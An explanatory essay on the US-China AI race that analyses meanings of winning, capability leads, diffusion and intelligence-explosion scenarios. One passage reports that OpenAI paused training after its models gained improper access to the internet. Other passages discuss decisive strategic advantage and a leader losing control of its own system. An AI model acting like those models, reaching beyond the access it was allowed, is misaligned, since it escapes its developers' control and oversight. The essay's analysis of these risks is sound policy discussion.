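# What It Means to Win the AI Race, and Whether the Size of a Lead Matters

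## The two contests and the claims made about them

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence. The United States and China are the main countries in it, and a handful of companies, most of them American, build the systems.

In September 2026 the presidents of the two countries described this competition in nearly opposite terms. On 29 September, the day he hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House, Donald Trump said there would be a winner and a loser, with no "second place", according to an agency report in Mint, *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. In a longer version of the remarks, published in Taiwan by 聯合新聞網 and credited to Fox News, *川普：誰掌握了「超級智慧」誰就贏了 不會有第二名*, Trump also said that whoever holds superintelligence wins, but said only that there would probably be no second place. Xi Jinping had visited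 the White House five days earlier. In the speech reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), he said competition between China and the United States should be "a race of catching up with one another, not a wrestle" that one side wins and the other loses.

Xi was talking about the whole relationship between the two countries, and he spoke before Trump made his remark. But he took the same line on AI in his talks with Trump that day, saying that the two countries compete in AI and have even more reasons to cooperate, as Xinhua's *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) records. Trump's remark reflects a settled view, or at least a slogan he repeats. He had already told the UN General Assembly that week that "whoever wins SI" wins, as Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’* reported. He said it again on 20 November, while announcing "joint guardrails"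 with China a day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

The slogan's meaning is less settled because of the word "superintelligence". Researchers use it for a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task, while Trump uses it for AI of any kind. "SI instead of AI", he told reporters after the lunch, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026). He thinks the word "artificial" sounds fake, according to Huo (2026) in *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI*. The White House said that Xi had also agreed to the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A listener can therefore take "whoever wins SI wins" as a claim about a future superhuman machine or about chatbots, chips and drones. The idea that there is no second place is somewhat plausible for such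 a machine, but it looks wrong for chatbots, since plenty of firms are profitable in second place.

### What the competitors are building

Most of the contest so far concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one takes compute, the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute is expensive, and the big technology firms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other AI infrastructure, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

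It is also the ingredient that a government can most easily withhold. Export controls legally limit which chips companies may sell to which countries. PolitiFact's *Trump says the US leads China by a lot in AI* reports that at the start of 2026 American rules barred Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from selling its most powerful line, Blackwell, to China, but that a decision of 13 January let it sell the next most powerful, the H200, with restrictions. In November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the US Commerce Department targeted a gap in the rules that had let Chinese firms use advanced American chips through data centres in other countries.

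A developer that is behind doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's work. It can start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, or use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy part of its ability. Exame's *'Meu foco é vencer a China'* (2026) reports that in early September the FBI and two other American security agencies named six Chinese AI companies and accused them of systematically distilling American frontier models. If the accusation is right, part of what the leader spends to extend its lead also helps its followers advance.

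Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary widely. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI more capable than that. One possible route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, including when nobody is checking.

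Alignment complicates the idea of winning, because a country that built a superintelligence first but could not control it would gain nothing from being first. Trump does not seem to give this much weight. In September he told reporters that he had no concern about AI causing human extinction but was concerned about losing the race (Exame). Two days after those remarks appeared, he argued that winning would itself help to deal with AI's risks, as AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, later gave a reason. According to Frudd, he told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

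That is a serious argument about the danger from a rival's AI, but it doesn't address the danger from one's own. Huo reported that in September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, cancelled the release of its most advanced model and paused training after its models gained improper access to the internet. Being ahead of China did not prevent this. Hurrying to stay ahead may have made it more likely, but that claim needs separate evidence.

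### Two contests under one name

The guests at Trump's lunch included the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who also has an AI company. Trump and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, would both say they are in the AI race, but Amodei would mean a race against other companies, several of which were represented at the lunch, while Trump would mean a race against China.

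The rivals in the state contest are countries, mainly the United States and China, while those in the company contest are firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The distinction matters partly because a change in one contest may not affect the other. If Anthropic overtakes OpenAI, the company contest has a new leader but the state contest is unchanged. Law also works differently in the two contests. Congress could bind every American company at that lunch with a single statute, and none of them would lose ground to another by obeying it. No legislature has authority over both the United States and China, so they have to rely on agreements, such as the channel for AI incidents they set up in September.

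A hypothetical example shows how much the two contests can differ. Suppose that American company A is two months ahead of American company B and eight months ahead of the best Chinese company, and that all three make one month of progress per month.

- Company A stops for three months to work on safety, and nobody else does. B passes it and ends up a month in front. The American lead over China shrinks from eight months to six, because B now holds it.
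- A law stops both American companies for the same three months. A keeps its two months over B. The American lead over China falls to five months.

So stopping alone costs the company its place and costs the country rather little. Stopping together costs the companies nothing against each other and costs the country more. (The sums assume that the Chinese company makes all its own progress. If it lives partly on distilling American models, an American pause slows it too, and the lead shrinks by less.)

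This partly explains who wants what. Huo reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a coordinated slowdown, which Meta and Nvidia did not support. A firm that fears a domestic rival has good reason to ask for a rule that binds both, but a politician who is thinking about China may see the same rule as helping China. In AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026), Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, argued against regulating the companies on the ground that "we'll lose the race to China". He was using the contest between states as a reason not to interfere in the contest between companies. Johnson could be right, but his argument depends on how many months a rule would delay the companies and how many months the country can spare. Without those two numbers, it would apply equally to a rule that delayed them by a week.

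The confusion also runs the other way, when a call for restraint among companies is treated as a move by one state against another. Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", called on the leading firms to slow down. A Chinese government spokesperson dismissed the proposal as unfair and as an attempt to hold back Chinese competition, according to WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026).

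Some people divide the race by what is being built rather than by who is competing. Mark Beall, a former AI policy official, told Congress in 2025 that there are two AI races, one for ordinary AI applications and one for superintelligence. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025), an opinion piece, builds on this by arguing that the United States should compete hard in areas such as drug discovery and drones but make sure that no one builds superintelligence. A person can accept both this division and the one between states and companies. But if the opinion piece is right, Trump's slogan fits the superintelligence race poorly, because the good outcome there is that nobody finishes.

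### Absolute and relative gains

Trump and Xi also differ over how to measure success, and scholars of international relations distinguish between absolute and relative gains. A country's absolute gain is how much better off it is than before. Its relative gain is how much it has improved compared with a rival, so a country can make either kind of gain without the other.

In this example, a single number, again made up, stands for everything a country gets out of AI. Country A, which is ahead, has to choose between selling its best chips to country B and restricting the trade.

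| | Country A | Country B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| A sells chips freely | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| A restricts chips | 104 | 82 | 22 |

With free sales, A gains 10 points and B gains 20. A government in country A that looks at absolute gains will favor this result, because A ends up with 110 points instead of 104. If the government looks at relative gains, it will see the same result as a loss because A's lead has halved, and it will give up 6 points to restrict the trade.

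Most governments presumably care about both, and the example can be used to calculate how much rivalry would change A's choice. Suppose the government in A values each option at its own gain minus some fraction *k* of B's gain. Free sales are then worth 10 − 20*k*, and restriction is worth 4 − 2*k*. The two are equal when *k* is one third, so A will restrict sales if it cares more than a third as much about denying B a point as about gaining one itself.

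American chip policy looks like this kind of scoring in practice. Trump suggested in November that China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips after two or three years, when newer chips will have overtaken them (CNA). The Blackwell chips will be as capable then as they are now, but the United States will have better ones. Waiting therefore makes sense only if the government is concerned with the gap between the two countries.

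Xi's picture of two runners catching up with one another uses the language of absolute gains, but it also serves his country's interests. The country in second place benefits most from a norm of catching up, and the country in first benefits most from the idea that the places are final. It is also reasonable to count relative gains. If a lead in AI turns into military power, B's 20 extra points may one day threaten A, and A's own 10 will do little to offset that. If the points are new medicines, B's gain harms no one. Whether relative gains matter therefore largely depends on what is gained, and the term "the AI race" covers both cases.

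### Ahead, or ahead by enough

Trump's remark does not quite fit either way of scoring. If there is a winner, a loser and no second place, then the sizes of the gap and the gains are irrelevant, and only who is in front at the end matters. Country A is in front in every row of the table, so someone who cares only about finishing first has no reason to prefer a lead of 22 to a lead of 10, except that a smaller lead is easier to lose before the end.

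The distinction matters for what people do. A capability lead is how far one developer's or country's best AI is ahead of a rival's, measured in months, test scores or another stated unit. Suppose a country has a twelve-month lead and needs six of those months to make its most advanced system safe before a rival has one like it. If it aims to be ahead by those six months, it has six more to spare and can slow down. If it aims only to finish ahead, it has no months to spare, because each one it gives up makes it slightly more likely to be overtaken. If the lead were only two months, a country that wants only to be in front would carry on as before, while one that needs six months would have to widen its lead or stop relying on a lead and seek an agreement.

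In September, Trump put the American lead over China at about a year. On the 29th he said why he had not wanted to do much with China on AI. "I didn’t want to do anything, because we’re leading," Mint quoted him as saying. That reasoning follows if the aim is to be first, but if the aim is to use the lead, being a year ahead could be the best reason to do something. Which view is right depends on questions that talk of winning mostly skips, namely how large a capability lead a country or company needs, over which rival and for what purpose, and whether a larger lead makes its holder any safer.

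## What counts as winning

People who say their country must win the AI race have at least five different results in mind, and a country can achieve one without achieving another. Some want to be first to reach a threshold such as AGI. Some want to leave the rival unable to compete. Some want to hold a lead of a stated size. Some want their AI to be the most widely used in the world. Others want to avoid a catastrophe and keep any hostile power from taking charge, regardless of who is first.

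| Meaning of winning | What would show it | Must the rival lose? | Can the winner lose it again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a threshold first | A system that passes an agreed test for AGI or superintelligence before the rival has one | It loses first place and perhaps nothing else | No, but it can lose whatever being first brought |
| Defeating the rival | The rival submits, or no longer has the means to build advanced AI | Yes | Only if the rival recovers |
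| Holding a lead of a stated size | A measured gap at least that large | It has to stay behind | Yes, at any time |
| Having the most widely used AI | Adoption rates at home, market share abroad | Abroad, mostly yes; at home, no | Yes, though usually slowly |
| Reaching a good outcome | No catastrophe and no hostile domination so far | No | Yes, at any time |

### Who holds which view

Trump's line that whoever wins superintelligence wins defines winning as reaching a threshold first, at least if he means a future machine. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), from RAND, an American research organisation that works on security policy, attributes a similar view to national security circles in Washington, who see a sprint that ends when one country introduces AGI, probably within a few years. It is hard to tell when a country has reached that threshold because, as former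 Biden Pentagon policy chief Colin Kahl points out in Chivvis and Kahl's podcast interview *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), people do not agree on what AGI and superintelligence mean. Two governments could study the same model and disagree about whether the race was over. Under this definition, a rival that reaches the threshold three weeks later has lost, though it may be no worse off.

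Hardly anyone in government says that the aim is to defeat China outright. The closest example Kahl mentions is Matt Pottinger, a China hawk who has written that the United States should contain its communist adversary, as it did in the Cold War, and wait for it to collapse. That goal applies to the whole rivalry, of which AI is one part, and Kahl thinks it is infeasible and probably reckless. A decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals permanently if it chose to, would make this kind of victory possible.

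James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that AGI would let a state defeat a nuclear power. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even a state with huge economic and military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. It would have to destroy all the peer's weapons in one strike or stop every one launched in return, and it could never test either plan under real conditions. The defender can use decoys, move weapons at random and keep its systems off any network. Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that a state may attack early because it fears that its rival will soon be able to defeat it. So a government that announced it was trying to defeat its rival could bring on a war even if Fearon is right that it could not succeed.

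Anthropic is the clearest example of a competitor that wants a lead of a stated size. Its policy paper *2028* (2026) says the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A lead measured in months is easier to check than "dominance". But Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* describes AI as a contest that "has to be won continually". A country that met the target in March could miss it in June because of one good Chinese release.

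David Sacks, as the White House's AI czar, proposed judging the race by whose technology the world uses. If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, "that's winning", and if 80 percent uses Chinese technology, that's losing (quoted in Kahl and Mitre, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*). The stack is everything AI runs on, from chips and data centres up to the models. The test is concrete, but "80 percent of the world" could mean people, countries or money. A country could take most of the world's spending on AI by selling to rich customers and still reach only a minority of the world's people. Abroad, a bigger American share generally means a smaller Chinese one, but both countries can gain at home, since American hospitals can use AI without keeping it out of Chinese hospitals.

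A good outcome is what most people would say they want if pressed, including many who talk about the other four kinds of winning. Kahl says the purpose of competing is to stay in control of one's own destiny, rather than to change China. The opinion piece arguing that nobody should build superintelligence also belongs here. No evidence can confirm a good outcome. A catastrophe would show that everyone had lost, but a year without one shows only that nobody has lost yet. The American and Chinese governments would also disagree about what counts as hostile domination. Anthropic fears a world in which authoritarian governments set the rules for AI, and Beijing has no reason to be happier with Washington setting them.

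People often want to win in one of these senses because they think it will help them win in another. Anthropic, for example, wants the lead because it thinks the arrival of very powerful AI will go better if democracies are ahead, so it should be willing to give up part of that lead whenever doing so makes a good outcome more likely.

### Five races and four fronts

Kahl and Jim Mitre, who works at RAND, think that the phrase "the AI race" hides several contests. In Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*, published in 2025, they counted five between the United States and China:

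1. a race to innovate, which is the familiar race to AGI;
2. a race to put AI to work in the armed forces and intelligence agencies;
3. a race to put it to work across the economy while managing the disruption;
4. a race to supply the rest of the world's AI, including the chips, data centres and technical standards;
5. a race to the bottom, in which both sides cut corners on safety, and which they want both sides to avoid.

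Kahl and Mitre think the United States may be narrowly ahead in the race to innovate but is much weaker in the others. Kahl's best evidence, which he gave to Chivvis, is that China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 35,000 in the United States. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he concluded that the most likely result is a split, with American firms ahead in the most advanced AI services and Chinese firms ahead in cheap models and in machines that use AI.

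The list covers most of the meanings in the table. The race to innovate has a threshold, and the next three races are about use. None of the five requires defeating China. The race to the bottom is a concern about the outcome, and "race" is a strange word for it because neither side can do well in it alone. If a Chinese company cuts corners and loses control of a dangerous system, American caution may not protect Americans.

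The bigger difficulty is combining the results of the different races. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, calls the five races a pentathlon, but a real pentathlon has a scoring table that converts times and distances into points. Nobody has said how many months of lead in models are worth ten points of market share in Africa. Jackson proposes counting net benefits, meaning AI's gains minus the losses from accidents, misuse and social disruption. The winner is the country that accumulates the most over time, so one that adopts AI late but manages the risks well could overtake the one that adopted it first. This is a sensible common measure for economic gains, but it's less obvious how to count a military advantage. The definition is also relative, so one country could win even if both did badly.

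Anthropic divides the same contest into four fronts: intelligence (who develops the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience (which countries remain politically stable while AI changes their economies). Neither military use nor safety is a separate front, though Anthropic argues that a close race would make companies and governments less careful.

Anthropic also says that it expects an ongoing contest for advantage, and that the word "race" can falsely suggest a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. It still ranks intelligence above the other three fronts, arguing that better models drive military power and attract customers. Anthropic sells frontier models, so both this ranking and the restrictions it wants on Chinese access to chips and American models suit its business. But it concedes, against that interest, that China could gain advantages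 that outweigh its deficit in intelligence if it put slightly weaker models to work faster and more effectively and sold them cheaply abroad.

### China's plan and the case for diffusion

China's government has a detailed plan for doing roughly that. The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, released its "AI Plus" opinions that August, directing ministries and local governments to spread AI through six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The plan calls for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and for China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035. Under global cooperation, it describes AI as an international public good and promises to help countries in the Global South build their own abilities.

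The targets are easier to hit than they sound. The plan does not say what the 70 percent is a percentage of, and it lists AI-powered phones, smart home devices and connected cars among the devices to promote. People replacing old phones could bring China much closer to the target without making factories more productive. The plan also does not show that China has chosen wide use of AI over reaching the AGI threshold. The South China Morning Post observed that the plan stops short of pursuing AGI, but the plan also calls for new model architectures and breakthroughs in very large computing clusters, which a country pursuing AGI would also want.

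Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy, a government or an army. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the main scholarly argument that diffusion matters more than invention. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have so many uses that they eventually change most industries. Ding disputes an older theory that a country rises by dominating invention in a few new, fast-growing sectors. He argues that a general-purpose technology raises a country's productivity only when ordinary firms in many industries adopt it, which takes decades and depends on having many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. He concludes that the country that trains those engineers best gains most, wherever the technology was invented.

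One of Ding's cases is Japan. Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics and other advanced sectors in the 1980s, but Japan did not overtake the United States, contrary to what the older theory implied. Ding argues that computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, where productivity surged in the 1990s.

David Kang offers a simpler explanation in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on Ding's book. He objects that Japan had far too few people to match the American economy, however well it spread computers. Ding replies that Japan came close enough to be a real challenger, with income per head peaking in the early 1990s at around 85 percent of the American level and total output at 71 percent.

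Those two figures are inconsistent. Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, and half as many people earning 85 percent as much would produce only about 43 percent of American output. Presumably one figure adjusts for differences in prices and the other does not. If we use the lower figure, Kang's objection has some merit, and Japan is weaker evidence for diffusion than it first appears. Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution is better evidence, because Britain had many fewer people than France and pulled ahead anyway.

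The pattern may not hold for AI. Daniel Drezner objects in the roundtable that the theory works only in retrospect, since nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a possibility that seems to me more serious for AI.

Ding's mechanism depends on training people, but AI may replace workers so quickly that it drives its own diffusion. If AI agents can do engineering that once required training a generation of graduates, the long lag in diffusion shrinks, and the country with the best agents also gains an edge in diffusion.

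Even people who agree that the race is about using AI disagree about who is ahead. Ding's book argued that the United States was better placed because it has more of the skills needed to spread AI through its economy. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead because it has put AI into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals.

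### Whether there is a finish line

*The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article by two American law professors for the website Lawfare, goes further and denies that the contest is a race (Arbel and Tokson, 2026). Arbel and Tokson argue that a race needs a finish line, such as reaching the Moon, whereas military AI is a continuing accumulation of dangerous capabilities. Each new capability gives its owner an advantage only until others copy it. To win in any lasting sense, they argue, a country would have to disable its competitor permanently, by conquest, by destroying its ability to do AI research or by threatening it with annihilation. In their view, American politicians who mean this by winning should say so.

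Their second argument is that leaders help followers catch up. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which spends time working through a problem before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but every competitor could see from the release that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Arbel and Tokson admit that a few companies and countries have kept their leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. But they argue that those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, while AI knowledge spreads through papers, paid access to models and staff who change jobs.

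This is persuasive against the claim that a leader will soon be the most useful supplier to everyone. The threshold view is harder to dismiss because it requires only a point after which the order of the competitors stops changing, not a finish line in the technology. Recursive self-improvement might create such a point. Arbel and Tokson answer that returns to research usually diminish, that chips and electricity will become the bottleneck, and that rivals will soon catch up once their own systems start improving themselves.

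That last step depends heavily on the returns to self-improvement. Suppose, as a great simplification, that a self-improving system doubles in ability every three months and a rival's system starts a year later. The rival improves at the same rate but stays at one sixteenth of the leader's level for as long as the doubling lasts. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the year's delay matters less and less. Arbel and Tokson recognise that a durable lead would require exponential growth, and they give reasons to doubt such growth but don't rule it out. Their case against a finish line is therefore strong if AI improves as other technologies have, but much weaker if AI speeds up its own development.

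Anthropic agrees that the AI race has no finish line but still wants the United States to build a larger lead. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026 and which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks by itself. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. A lead of a few months can be valuable even if it doesn't end the race. Arbel and Tokson accept that a lead is worth having, but they compare it to a lead in any other global industry, which governments weigh against safety and other concerns. They and Anthropic disagree mainly about how much a temporary lead is worth.

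### The bomb, the Moon and an idle model

Two historical contests and an invented one show how far the five meanings can diverge.

| | American atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | Moon landing, 1969 | Country with the best model and little use of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold first | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its model passes the test |
| Rival defeated | Japan, yes; the Soviet Union, no | No | No |
| Lead of a stated size | About four years, then gone | Yes, and it never closed | Yes, while it lasts |
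| Most widely used | A poor fit for a weapon | A poor fit | No |
| Good outcome | In part | Yes, though not because of the landing | Unknown |

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union, with far fewer resources, tested its own just over four years later, on 29 August 1949. As the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* argues, being first clearly mattered in the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had got the bomb before the United States. It is less clear that coming second made much difference in the Cold War. Reaching the same threshold first can therefore be decisive in one contest and not in another, depending on whether the countries are already fighting for survival.

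The American monopoly on the atomic bomb did not make the Soviet Union obedient. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* describes how Secretary of State James Byrnes jokingly threatened the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, with an atomic bomb from his "hip pocket" in September 1945, and it treats the episode as a crude failure. While the monopoly lasted, communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin that June. The monopoly may still have had some effect without any threats, and the Wilson Center raises the possibility that Hiroshima and Nagasaki intimidated Stalin in August 1945.

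American officials also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that decisions about diplomacy, troop deployments and demobilisation depended on its length. Experts had predicted a Soviet bomb around 1952, according to American Heritage's *1949 Fifty Years Ago* (1999), but the first Soviet test came in 1949. A government that had planned to use the whole lead would have had about three years less than it expected. Anyone who wants an AI lead of a stated size has the same problem, because when the lead ends depends on the rival's progress, which the rival has good reason to hide.

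The Moon landing is the clearest case of a finish line, and the White House's 2025 AI plan appeals to it with the phrase "Just like we won the space race". But the United States chose that finish line after the Soviet Union had put up the first satellite in 1957 and the first person in orbit in April 1961. John F. Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing the following month. If the race had been to orbit, the Soviet Union would have won it. The Soviet Union never landed anyone on the Moon, so the American lead there lasted as long as the Soviet Union did, but the Soviet Union lost little besides prestige. A government that gets to define AGI could also choose its own finish line, by picking a definition that it is about to meet.

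In a hypothetical example, country X has a model a year ahead of country Y's, but X uses AI in 10 percent of its work and Y in 60 percent. Where people use AI, X's model raises output by 30 percent and Y's by 20 percent. Multiplying the share of work by the improvement gives a gain of 3 percent for X's economy and 12 percent for Y's. X could match Y's gain by using AI in 40 percent of its work. If it stayed at 10 percent, it would need a model that raised output by 120 percent, four times the current improvement.

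X is winning by the size of its lead, but Y is ahead in using AI. Judging use by Jackson's net benefits could put X ahead there too. If Y adopted AI so hastily that accidents and fraud reduced its gain by 10 points, while X lost only half a point, Y would be left with a gain of 2 percent and X with 2.5 percent.

This arithmetic treats hours of work as roughly interchangeable. The case for diffusion depends on that assumption, which is inconsistent with the threshold view. Suppose X's 10 percent includes the laboratory building its next model and the agency that defends its networks. Then X may be using very little AI overall but still using it in the places that decide the contest. If the 10 percent is mostly office workers summarising email, Y has much less to worry about.

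## Whether being first could settle the contest

If a small lead could become permanent, Trump would be right that there is no second place, and the leading country would have little reason to care how many hospitals used its AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the standard definition of such a "decisive strategic advantage". A competitor has one when its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025).

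Technological leads are not usually like that. KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, records that in some historical cases the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A lead of that ordinary size would have to be worth far more in AI than it was in other technologies. The argument that it would be has five premises:

1. AI will speed up AI research.
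2. The leader's AI will therefore improve faster than the rival's, and the gap will grow.
3. The leader can turn the gap into military or economic power before the rival catches up or reacts.
4. The leader will use that power.
5. The leader will control the system it has built.

A country wins for good only if all five premises hold. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all five together about a 33 percent chance. If only the fourth premise fails, the leader could have settled the contest but chose not to. If only the fifth fails, the contest may be over, but no country has won it.

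### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to mean billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, that could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He illustrates the effect of such a lead with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

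Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the 20 to 30 year technological lead in the Gulf War. This roughly follows from his own numbers. If a century of technological progress happens in a decade, that is ten times the normal pace, so a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of normal progress.

Aschenbrenner also says that after a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* puts the American lead over China at seven months. For that to equal a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, the technology would have to advance between 34 and 51 times as fast as usual. But Aschenbrenner argues that the first superintelligences might give a decisive advantage even before anyone has used them to invent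 much, because they could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking.

### What six months is worth

Months are a poor unit for a lead when progress is speeding up. If capability doubles every *D* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the rival. The same six months can then mean very different things:

| Capability doubles every | A six-month lead is a factor of |
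|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 2 |
| 3 months | 4 |
| 1 month | 64 |

It isn't obvious what the leader has 64 times as much of. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that there is no agreed scale for intelligence, and that the choice of scale affects how progress looks. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in rating points, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Odds of 64 to 1 correspond to a gap of about 720 rating points, which is large but less suggestive of world domination.

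The table also assumes that the lead stays at six months while progress speeds up, but that depends on who speeds up. Suppose the leader and the rival both double their capability every year, and the leader is six months ahead, so it is 1.4 times as capable. The leader then builds an AI researcher that lets it double its capability every month.

- If the rival builds its own AI researcher six months later, the leader has doubled six times by then and is 64 times as capable.
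- If the rival gets a copy after two months, the leader is about five times as capable.
- If the rival gets a copy on the first day, the leader is still only 1.4 times as capable, and its lead has shrunk from six months to two weeks, because half a doubling now takes half a month.

The same invention can therefore greatly widen a lead or nearly erase it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued for something like the first case. He assumed that AI would bring a new industrial revolution, 10 to 100 times as fast as the old one, with many projects advancing at once. He reasoned that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have beaten the entire world of 30 years earlier. At ten times the speed, a three-year lead would be enough, and at a hundred times the speed, a lead of less than four months would be. He put the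 chance that a single project would get that far ahead at 30 percent or more. He later added a note saying that the argument "made a big mistake", so the 30 percent deserves little weight, though the arithmetic for converting years of lead at different speeds is correct.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The first premise is true, as AI already contributes to AI research. Ord's examples include a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, which is most of what an AI chip does, and AI systems that write code for their successors and run experiments to improve them. How large this effect will become is an open question. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the central role of coding agents may be an early stage of an intelligence explosion. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American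 government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

One limit is the time each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. In each round, an AI system has to design a successor, and then somebody has to train and test it. In a toy model from 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. Ord shows that growth of this kind requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If every round takes at least a month, capability can grow faster than exponentially, but it can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain from each round.

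Even so, the rival could lose, because a leader does not need infinite ability to win. But the length of a round matters as much as the length of the lead. A leader who is six months ahead is six rounds ahead if a round takes a month, but only one round ahead if it takes six months. Ord warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. He also told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible.

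Compute is another limit, since AI researchers have to test their ideas on the same chips that everyone else wants. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled a company whose pool of research talent grows a thousandfold, with every new AI researcher as good as the best human ones. In the model, progress speeds up only 25 times. That figure hasn't been tested by experience, but a speedup that size would still be large. Something that now doubles every year would double about every two weeks, and a company that stayed six months ahead would have more than 5,000 times as much of it as its rival. So the compute bottleneck is a much better argument against an infinite explosion than against a decisive lead.

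Experience so far gives little support to the second premise, that the leader's gap will grow. The AI Futures Project says that all the big American and Chinese companies are within a year or so of each other, and seven months is well within Bostrom's historical range. Anyone who thinks the explosion has yet to start can fairly reply that we should expect small gaps now, but then the premise is a forecast.

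### How fast a lead leaks

A rival can learn from the leader without stealing anything. It can distil the leader's models, hire its staff and study what it publishes. Forethought, a research organisation focused on the transition to advanced AI, thinks OpenAI's announcement of o1 was enough to make similar systems much easier to reproduce. The announcement included a graph of how performance rose with the computing time spent on an answer.

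Stealing AI technology is faster than developing it. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that security at American labs was so weak that China could easily steal their algorithms, or even the weights (trained parameters) of a finished model. A government that stole the weights of a model capable of AI research could start its own intelligence explosion without having trained a model itself. If it was also less careful than the United States, he argued, it might reach superintelligence first.

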